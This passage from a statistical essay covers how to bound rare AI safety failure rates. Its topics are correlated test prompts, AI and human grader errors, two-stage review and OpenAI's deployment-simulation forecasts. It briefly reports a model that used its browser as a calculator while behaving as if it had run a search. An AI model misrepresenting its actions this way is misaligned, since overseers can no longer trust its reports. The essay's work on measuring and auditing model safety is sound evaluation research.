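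Kaur advises against replacing 300 with 158 in the formula for the upper bound when the 300 reworded prompts produce no failures. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and 157.9 is not such a number. The design effect describes how much an estimate varies, and two patterns of failure can have the same variance but different chances of producing no failures in a test.

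Suppose a system has a 1 percent failure rate and a ρ of 0.1. If it fails about 11 percent of the time on 9 percent of templates and never on the others, it will pass all 300 prompts 14 percent of the time. If instead it always fails on one template in a thousand, never fails on a tenth of them, and fails 1 percent of the time on the rest, it will pass all the prompts 6.5 percent of the time. The binomial formula gives 4.9 percent for 300 prompts and 20 percent for 158, and neither figure matches either case.

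Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary smoothly from one template to another. With ρ at 0.1, the model gives a system with a 1 percent failure rate a 12 percent chance of showing no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.4 percent, compared with 1.0 percent if the prompts were independent and 1.9 percent from the shortcut. The shortcut is too cautious in this example, but the beta-binomial bound depends on ρ, and a test with no failures gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to take it from another test or an earlier model.

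A tester who cannot justify any value of ρ can count groups instead of outputs. The share of groups with at least one failure can't be lower than the share of outputs that fail, so an upper bound on the group failure rate is also an upper bound on the output failure rate. For 30 templates with no failures, that bound is 9.5 percent. The bound is weak, but it holds however similar the rewordings are, provided that the templates are independent.

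Counting groups also gave the cautious bound of 3 percent for the malicious emails sent in bulk to OpenAI's agents. With ρ at 0.1, the beta-binomial bound for those emails is 0.11 percent.

### Experiments that ran the same prompts many times

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), four models, including GPT-4o, answered about 225 safety prompts three times each. The average failure rate was 14.4 percent, but 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs had no failures. That share would have been only about 65 percent if each model's failures had been spread evenly over its prompts, and 85.6 percent if every prompt had either always or never failed. The results were therefore close to all-or-nothing, partly because the models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes answers vary as little as possible.

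Broadwater also ran the prompts up to 100 times each, and reports that most estimates of the failure probability settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk. It does underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but it doesn't systematically underestimate the average failure rate. The average over single runs matches the true rate in the long run, however the failures are spread.

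The distinction matters for a result in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026). With three runs per prompt, the models Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 runs on each of the same 90 prompts, they failed 19.5 and 7.8 percent of the time. The scoring rules give half marks for some failures, so the 100-run results correspond to scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Three runs of the same prompts should have produced similar scores, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Something besides the number of runs, perhaps a difference in how the scores were calculated, must account for much of it.

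A single run is also an unreliable guide to how a model treats a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and an AI grader labelled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received different labels in different runs. Some of these differences came from the grader, which sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

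For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label from 20 runs 92.5 percent of the time. When Larsen compared runs with the majority of five runs at the same temperature, agreement fell from 98.7 percent at temperature 0 to 90.3 percent at temperature 1. By a stricter measure, 89 percent of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were.

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, which raised agreement to 95 percent. This is a sensible way to find a model's usual response to a prompt, but it works poorly for rare failures. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", and a single run will agree with it 95 percent of the time. A tester who records only the majority label will miss the one failure.

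### Rates below 1 percent

The failure rates in these experiments are mostly well above 1 percent. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9 percent of runs, and even the better of Broadwater's two models gave harmful answers in 1.3 percent.

The best evidence at a lower rate comes from *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), which covers nearly 5,700 prompts from the AIR-Bench safety benchmark. A Gemma model answered each prompt 5 times in one test and 150 times in another. Its rate of unsafe responses was 0.63 percent in both, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 84 to 290. A Qwen model gave unsafe responses more often. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in 5 runs, 790 had at least one in 150 runs.

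Only 5 percent of the prompts made Gemma fail at least once in 150 runs, and on those prompts it failed in about 12 percent of runs on average. If every prompt had shared Gemma's average failure rate of 0.63 percent, about 61 percent of them would have produced at least one failure. The failures were therefore concentrated in a small share of prompts, even at an overall rate below 1 percent. These figures imply that ρ is at least 0.12, so 150 runs of one prompt give no more information about the overall rate than running about eight separate prompts once each. The results come from one model on one benchmark of risky requests.

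The advice on how many runs to use works less well for rare failures. Twenty to fifty runs may be enough to measure the failure rate of a prompt that fails 10 percent of the time, but if a prompt fails 0.3 percent of the time, 50 runs have only a 14 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

Testers can partly make up for this by choosing which prompts to run again. A program trained on the prompts' wording ranked the prompts on which Gemma had not yet failed by their risk of failure. Gemma went on to fail on 7.1 percent of the tenth rated riskiest, compared with 3.8 percent overall. Choosing prompts this way finds more failures for the same money, but a failure rate taken from the chosen prompts would be too high unless the tester corrected for the selection.

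### Error bars for small and clustered tests

Miller's paper, the usual starting point for error bars on AI tests, recommends clustered standard errors, whose variance includes an extra term for every pair of results from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the ordinary one. At that ratio, the test's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers to the same question as answers to separate questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids this by treating repeated runs of each question as a group.

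For rare failures, the clustered formula is simple. If the groups are of equal size and group i contains kᵢ failures, the standard error as a share of the measured rate is approximately

√(k₁² + k₂² + …) / total number of failures

When a test runs each prompt several times, its precision depends on how many separate prompts failed rather than how many outputs did. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts ten times each and sees nine failures. The standard error is a third of the measured failure rate if the failures came from nine different prompts, but as large as the rate itself if they all came from one.

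Both kinds of standard error rely on the normal approximation, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT) and needs many independent groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the approximation on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. Clustered intervals were also too narrow in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for independent questions, and a Bayesian beta-binomial model for grouped ones. They accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions.

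Bowyer and colleagues' advice needs care when failures are rare. They drew the true success rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so few of their simulated systems had failure rates below 1 percent. After 300 independent tests with no failures, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson bound is 0.89 percent, below the exact bound of 0.99 percent. A system that fails 0.95 percent of the time has a 5.7 percent chance of showing no failures in 300 tests, so the Wilson bound would be too low slightly more often than the 5 percent its confidence level allows. They consider the exact bound too wide in general, but it is the safer choice for a claim that a failure rate is low.

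A test with very few groups cannot measure the variation between them. When Qiu took 40 programming tasks from a single project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other systems' results, restored coverage to about 95 percent. The same correction gave coverage of at least 93 percent on the mathematics problems.

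Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts are related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning and finds that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent prompts than their size suggests. But prompts in a group can have similar results without sharing a source. Qiu grouped the problems in another mathematics benchmark by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. This reflected changes in the mix of easy and hard problems, and ordinary intervals were wide enough once the mix was held constant.

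### What a test report should state

An outsider can check these calculations only if the developer publishes the counts. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result includes the unit of analysis, the exact number of trials and failures in that unit, the number of runs per prompt, and ρ or an upper limit on it. It also includes two upper bounds, an exact one from the raw counts and one that allows for clustering. Miller suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

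Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and cases. None of the documents described how results within a group were related. The Claude 2 report, which found four failures among 328 prompts, comes closest. It mentions that on one of those prompts the model went wrong in about half of its five responses.

A developer could list, in a few lines, how many prompts never failed, how many failed once, how many failed twice and so on. This would give outsiders most of the information they need. They could calculate the failure rate per response and per prompt, estimate ρ if there were enough failures, and see whether 30 failures in 10,000 responses came from 30 prompts or from one. They would still need to know how the developer chose the prompts, because a thousand independent prompts can all be unlike the ones users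 write.

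## Mistakes by the grader when real failures are rare

The failure count in a test is the number of outputs that a grader flagged as failures. Graders miss some failures and flag some good outputs. When a system rarely fails, the mistaken flags distort the count more than the missed failures do, because almost all the outputs are good and any of them could be wrongly flagged.

Suppose a grader catches 95 percent of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of good outputs (its false positive rate). On average, 10,000 outputs from each of the two chatbots would give these counts:

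| | 5 percent chatbot | 0.3 percent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 30 |
| Failures flagged | 475 | 28.5 |
| Good outputs flagged | 95 | 99.7 |
| Flag rate | 5.7% | 1.28% |
| Share of flags that are real | 83% | 22% |

The first chatbot's flag rate is a fair estimate of its failure rate, but the second chatbot's flag rate is more than four times its failure rate. With this grader, half the flags are real failures when the failure rate is about 1 percent, and most are false when it is lower.

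False flags also make improvements harder to detect. Halving the failure rate from 5 to 2.5 percent lowers the flag rate by 41 percent, but halving it from 0.3 to 0.15 percent lowers the flag rate by only 11 percent, from 1.28 to 1.14 percent of outputs. Detecting that smaller change with 80 percent power takes about 95,000 outputs from each version, compared with 15,662 for a perfect grader.

When real failures are rare, even a small false positive rate can account for most of the failures reported. Sharma and colleagues' classifier found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 percent of Claude conversations, or 7.6 in 10,000. If it wrongly flagged 4 in 10,000 harmless conversations, more than half of those findings would be false.

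### Correcting for a known grader

A tester who knows how often the grader makes each mistake can work back to the true failure rate. Let p be the failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. Flags come from the failures it catches and the good outputs it gets wrong:

flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI graders, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in terms of failure rates, as here. For the two chatbots, the correction gives (5.7 − 1)/94, or 5 percent, and (1.282 − 1)/94, or 0.3 percent.

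The correction works perfectly here because the tester knows f exactly. If the tester only believes that f is 1 percent, the same flag rates could come from quite different failure rates:

| Grader's real false positive rate | Failure rate behind 5.7% flags | Failure rate behind 1.282% flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 5.25% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 5.00% | 0.30% |
| 1.25% | 4.75% | 0.03% |

An error of 0.25 percentage points in f changes the first chatbot's estimated failure rate by about 0.25 points and the second's by about 0.27. That is small compared with the first chatbot's failure rate but almost as large as the second's. Errors in sensitivity do less harm. If the grader catches 80 percent of failures instead of the assumed 95, the true rates are 5.9 and 0.36 percent, so both estimates were too low by the same proportion.

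Chance makes the problem worse in small tests. With 300 outputs from the 0.3 percent chatbot, the grader flags fewer than three about 26 percent of the time, and the formula then gives a negative failure rate. Rounding that up to zero makes the chatbot look perfect, even though the test gives almost no information about its failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, which found that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

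Fiedler mainly warns against measuring a grader's error rates once and using them to compare models, because the grader may detect one model's mistakes more easily than another's. Fiedler scores graders by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus false positive rate, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In biology, one comparison that used shared error rates confidently ranked the more accurate model as worse.

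When failures are rare, much smaller shifts in the grader's error rate can mislead. Suppose a new version of the chatbot that failed 0.3 percent of the time fails half as often but writes longer answers, and the grader wrongly flags 1.15 percent of them instead of 1 percent. The flag rate stays at about 1.3 percent, and a tester who reuses the old correction will see no improvement.

Even a grader with a high J can produce mostly false flags when failures are rare. The grader in the running example has a J of 0.94, yet 78 percent of its flags on the second chatbot are false. A grader that catches only 60 percent of failures but wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of good outputs has a J of 0.60, and only 36 percent of its flags on the same chatbot would be false. This grader is the better choice for rare failures, as long as the tester knows what share of failures it misses.

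### Validating the grader

Measuring a false positive rate requires running the grader on outputs that a trusted person has already judged to be good. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 good outputs with no false flags. To have a reasonable chance of passing, the grader needs a real rate well below 0.1 percent. A grader with a real rate of 0.05 percent would get through 3,000 good outputs without a mistake only 22 percent of the time.

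Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires known failures, which are scarce when the failure rate is low. To show with 95 percent confidence that a grader catches more than 95 percent of failures, testers need at least 59 known failures, and the grader has to catch all 59. The second chatbot produces that many in about 20,000 outputs, and a person would have to read all of them to find the failures without relying on the grader. Testers can plant failures or take them from a worse model, but a grader that catches those may still miss the chatbot's own.

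Actual validation sets can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by scientific reviewers made similar points, and corrected the results with Rogan and Gladen's formula. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 percent. The paper's final intervals account for this uncertainty, but a validation set of that size would be too small to measure a failure rate of 0.3 percent.

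A person who checks 3,000 of the chatbot's outputs to validate a grader has also measured the chatbot's failure rate directly, and should have found about nine failures. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examine when human labels are better used to correct an AI grader than to measure the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, direct human measurement was more precise than any of the seven AI graders they tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for graders, GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

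Their variance formula shows how the AI grader affects the estimates for the two chatbots if people label a random sample of outputs and the grader labels an unlimited number. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the corrected AI estimate has 28 percent of the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. At 0.3 percent it has 3.8 times the variance, so the tester would do better to ignore the AI grader.

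Other estimators avoid this loss. Fiedler examines one called PPI++, which starts with the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it if the grader flagged a larger or smaller share of that sample than of the other outputs. With the same grader and unlimited AI labels, PPI++ can reduce the variance by 78 percent when the failure rate is 5 percent, but by only 21 percent when it is 0.3 percent. A developer who wants a precise estimate of the lower rate therefore still needs most of the human labels that would be required without the grader.

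A tester who can choose which outputs to label should choose nearly all good ones. For the second chatbot, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of about 150 good outputs to every known failure, because uncertainty about how often the grader flags good outputs adds far more to the final error than uncertainty about how often it misses failures.

### How stable AI graders are

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same between validation and use. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether AI graders give the same verdicts when their instructions are reworded without changing the meaning. They took 500 records of AI agents at work from two safety benchmarks and asked graders whether each agent had followed a written safety policy. Then they restructured the policy's sentences, swapped in synonyms, or moved its exceptions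 to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

Graders sometimes give different verdicts on an identical prompt, even at temperature 0. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the original prompt three times and subtracted this background rate from the changes they saw after rewording. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records and the other graders between 200 and 300:

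| Grader | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none |

Moving the exceptions changed 9.1 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the background rate, and restructuring sentences changed 10.4 percent of Gemini's. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, was unaffected by rewording but still gave inconsistent verdicts on identical prompts. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of the small models' verdicts.

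Some of these changes are understandable because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases. But for the four small graders, 18 to 43 percent of the changes came from rewording the policy on clear-cut cases. They treat this share as an upper limit because moving an exception may make it seem more important. On clear-cut cases, rewording changed 2.7 to 6.5 percent of verdicts, at least nine times the second chatbot's failure rate.

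These figures are not false positive rates for ordinary use, because agent records in a safety benchmark look more suspicious than a typical chatbot answer. A grader's verdicts would probably vary less on something like a recipe. The experiment still gives testers a reason to choose the grader's model version and exact instructions before validating it, and to validate it again if either changes.

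Replacing the grader can have a larger effect. In Larsen's experiment on harmful requests, two AI graders agreed on 89.1 percent of labels. At least one was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least about 5.5 percent. Switching from one grader to the other lowered the share of requests on which Llama 3.1 8B seemed inconsistent from 32 to 27.3 percent, although the model's answers were the same.

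A grader's sensitivity also depends on the kind of failure. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI graders on clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often a grader scored the flawed note lower. Eight grader designs did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when it was a missing fact, where chance is 50 percent. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem.

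It helped to make the grader list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Of two methods, one caught 36.9 percent of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes, while the other caught 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent. Audits of AI-written notes have found that omissions are the most common type of error, so a developer who validated a grader on notes with added facts would greatly overestimate its sensitivity in practice.

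*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that AI graders caught about 20 percent of failure patterns when checking agents that handle transactions over several turns. In one case the grader flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true failure rate. That is a little too strong if the share of individual failures the grader catches is known. If a grader that catches a fifth of failures flags none of 300 outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5 percent, instead of the 1 percent for a grader that catches every failure. The paper's 20 percent cannot be used directly in this calculation because it is a share of patterns, and no bound covers a kind of failure that the grader never recognises.

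### People also miss rare failures

Developers usually validate AI graders against human labels, which also contain errors. People are more likely to miss something they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

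Breast cancer screening closely matches the second chatbot, since radiologists find three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. They missed a much higher share of the cancers in daily work than in that session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for airport screeners and drivers, and describes the effect as stubborn.

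*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people distinguish targets from other items just as well when targets are rare, but require more evidence before reporting one. The effect was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Attention may also play a part. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most missed targets to drifting attention.

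Applying these results to people who grade AI outputs takes some caution. In most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and few conditions went below 1 percent. They could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, and the smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Searching an image for a tumour also differs from judging whether an answer is harmful. In some experiments, people who sorted items into categories without feedback widened the rare category to include borderline cases. A grader who does the same with a well-behaved chatbot will raise more false flags, which distort the estimate more than misses do when failure rates are low.

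Adding more graders may not help, because they can share the same bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells. When 10 percent of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51.1 percent of those images, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Voting reduces misses only when each person is right more often than not on the images that do show cancer.

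Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Some participants practised on feedback images in which that share was raised to half, and they missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Among groups who saw feedback images at the natural rate, the best result came from asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then adjusting the averages using known cases. With this method, groups of nine missed about 9 percent of cancers and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of healthy cells. Those error rates are good when a fifth of cases are positive, but at a rate of 0.3 percent, only 8 percent of flagged cells would be cancerous.

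There is less direct evidence on people checking AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and rejected 10 percent of the correct ratings. Errors were not rare in this study, since about a quarter of the judgments concerned planted ones. If people graded the second chatbot with the same accuracy, only about 1 percent of their flags would be real failures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking the steps of a computer-using agent missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

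How common AI graders expect failures to be may also affect their grading. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts of financial figures to review and charged it a notional cost for each look at the original statement. The model looked more often when told that errors were more common. It caught 32 percent of defective drafts with one look and all of them with nine. Telling an AI grader that failures are rare could therefore make it less likely to find them.

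### Checking the flags and a sample of the rest

In two-stage grading, a cheap AI grader reads every output, and a person then more carefully checks every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. For 10,000 outputs from the second chatbot, the person would read about 128 flagged outputs and perhaps 300 unflagged ones.

Having a person check the flags removes most false positives. The reviewer's job is also easier than checking every output, because 22 percent of the flags are real failures, compared with 0.3 percent of all outputs. But the result depends on the reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer as accurate as *EduPanel*'s experts would confirm about 13 of the 28 or 29 real failures and 10 of the 100 false ones. The total of about 23 would be fairly close to the true number of failures, but nearly half of those 23 would be false.

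Reviewers should preferably not know which outputs the AI flagged. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs in one unlabelled pile prevents the flags from influencing reviewers, and about 7 percent of the pile would still be real failures.

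The random sample is there to estimate what the first grader missed:

estimated failures = confirmed flags + failures in the sample × (unflagged outputs / sample size)

In this example, the AI grader misses an average of 1.5 failures among 9,872 unflagged outputs, and a sample of 300 of those outputs has about a 5 percent chance of including one. If it does, that failure counts as 33, and the estimate rises from 28 failures to 61. If the sample contains none, the tester can't rule out nearly 100 missed failures. Ruling out even ten in this batch would take a sample of about 2,550. The grader has already removed the outputs that looked most like failures, so the failures that remain are rarer and harder for a person to recognise.

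A tester can make the first grader less strict, because the second stage will remove the extra false flags. A grader that catches 99 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of good outputs would send 528 outputs to the reviewer and miss 0.3 failures on average instead of 1.5. That improvement is worth the extra review if the 99 percent is right. But to show with 95 percent confidence that the grader catches at least 99 percent of failures, the tester would need to run it on 299 known failures without a miss, and the chatbot would need about 100,000 outputs to produce that many.

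A poor first grader makes the random sample more valuable. If it caught only a fifth of failures, it would leave 24 in the unflagged pile, and a sample of 300 would have about an even chance of finding at least one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the same trade-off for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did so by also reviewing some unflagged cases. When the AI caught every error it was capable of detecting, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Reviewing unflagged cases still helped because the AI could not detect some types of error at all.

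## Testing on samples of real conversations

Even with a perfect grader, a tester will measure the wrong failure rate if the test prompts differ from the ones users send. Many safety tests use deliberately hard prompts, and testers can't convert the failure rate on those prompts into a failure rate in real use unless they know how often users send similar ones.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The hard prompts come from real conversations in which a model had misbehaved:

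| Type of content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Failures involving sexual content were about 60 times as common on hard prompts as in actual use, and those involving graphic violence were about 1,200 times as common, so no single factor would convert one rate into the other. Sexual content was the most common of these failures in actual use but only the third most common on hard prompts.

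GPT-5.4 and its three predecessors had no failures on the hard extremism prompts, but in use the failure rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The set of hard prompts was probably too small to show much. Later models score 92.5, 96.2 and 98.1 percent on extremism in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which fits a set of 53 prompts. With that many prompts, no failures gives an upper bound of 5.5 percent on the failure rate, and only for prompts of the same kind.

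### Why a clean result needs a link to real use

Suppose a chatbot fails on every prompt in Welsh and on no others. If one in 100,000 of the testers' prompts is in Welsh, a test of 300 prompts has a 99.7 percent chance of finding no failures. If the company then launches the chatbot in Wales and 30 percent of prompts there are in Welsh, its failure rate will be 30 percent. Kaur argues more generally that prompts that cause failures can be arbitrarily rare in the test but common in use, so a test that finds no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless the tester assumes some relation between the test prompts and the prompts users will send.

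One possible assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in use as in the test. Each failing kind of prompt then adds at most w times as much to the failure rate in use as it adds in the test, so

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in the test

If w is 10, the upper bound after 300 tests without a failure is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. In the Welsh example, w is 30,000, so the bound is useless because it exceeds 100 percent.

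Testers who use hard prompts have to assume instead that their test includes every kind of failing prompt at least as often as users send it. If that is true, the failure rate in use can't be higher than the rate in the test, and a test with no failures is strong evidence that failures in use are rare. But to be sure of it, they would have to know in advance every kind of prompt that makes the model fail.

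Kaur also measured how much prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench resemble ordinary use, comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity score was based on words and another on a neural network's representation of meaning. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with real queries. By a separate measure of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so testers can't treat even the two combined as a sample of ordinary use.

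The gap in similarity is partly because real use is so varied. People ask chatbots about everything, so two real queries picked at random are probably unlike each other too. Another reason is that LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark of attacks could be very different from ordinary use and still be close to what real attackers write, as its designers intended. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to check this. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

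### Simulating a release

A developer with an earlier model already in use has a more direct way to get typical prompts, which is to take them from that model's conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their version of this deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
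2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

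The researchers use the same AI grader before and after release, so a constant grading error affects both rates. A close match between the two rates therefore shows that the simulated conversations were realistic, but not that the grader was right.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. The researchers left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, traffic from outside developers' software, and conversations with attached files. The conversations are therefore not a random sample of everything people do with OpenAI's models. If a model fails mainly when it reads attached files, neither the forecast nor the check after release will show it.

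The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so a problem that builds up over several of the new model's replies may not appear. Williams and colleagues simulated several replies per conversation in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### How rare a new failure can be and still turn up

When an audit finds no new kind of failure, the developer needs to know how common one could still be. Williams and colleagues calculated this for about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, which they sampled after its release. They required at least ten cases of a new kind of failure in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5 percent chance of missing any of them. To keep the total chance at 5 percent, the chance of missing each kind must be no more than a tenth of that:

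P(fewer than 10 cases) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

Let λ be the expected number of cases. For a rare failure, the chance of exactly k cases is very close to e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!, a formula known as the Poisson distribution. Adding up the chances for 0 to 9 cases gives 0.005 when λ is 20, so the detection limit is

20 / 700,000 = 0.00286 percent

The requirement of ten cases accounts for most of the difference between this limit and the rule of three:

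| Requirement | Expected cases needed | Limit with 700,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| One case of one kind of failure | 3.0 | 0.00043% |
| Ten cases of one kind | 15.7 | 0.0022% |
| Ten cases of each of ten kinds | 20.0 | 0.00286% |

A new kind of failure with a rate just below the final limit would occur about 2,900 times in 100 million responses. The limit also depends on the sample size. For a simulation of 200,000 conversations before release, the same rule gives a limit of 0.01 percent, or 10,000 failures in 100 million responses.

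The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a kind of failure that appears at least ten times. If the audit detected only half of the cases and still needed to detect ten, the limit would double. There would be no limit for a kind of failure it could never detect. Williams and colleagues give one example in support of their assumption. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They ran their audit after the release, but it would have found this behaviour beforehand. They describe this evidence as limited because the behaviour was fairly common. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new.

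OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a lower figure, about one in 200,000 messages, for the rarest behaviour the method can be expected to measure. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 3.5 cases on average. A grader already looking for the behaviour would have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one case, but the chance of getting the ten cases needed to identify an unknown behaviour would be only 0.3 percent.

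### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4 and made forecasts in retrospect for earlier models. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across these releases, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses:

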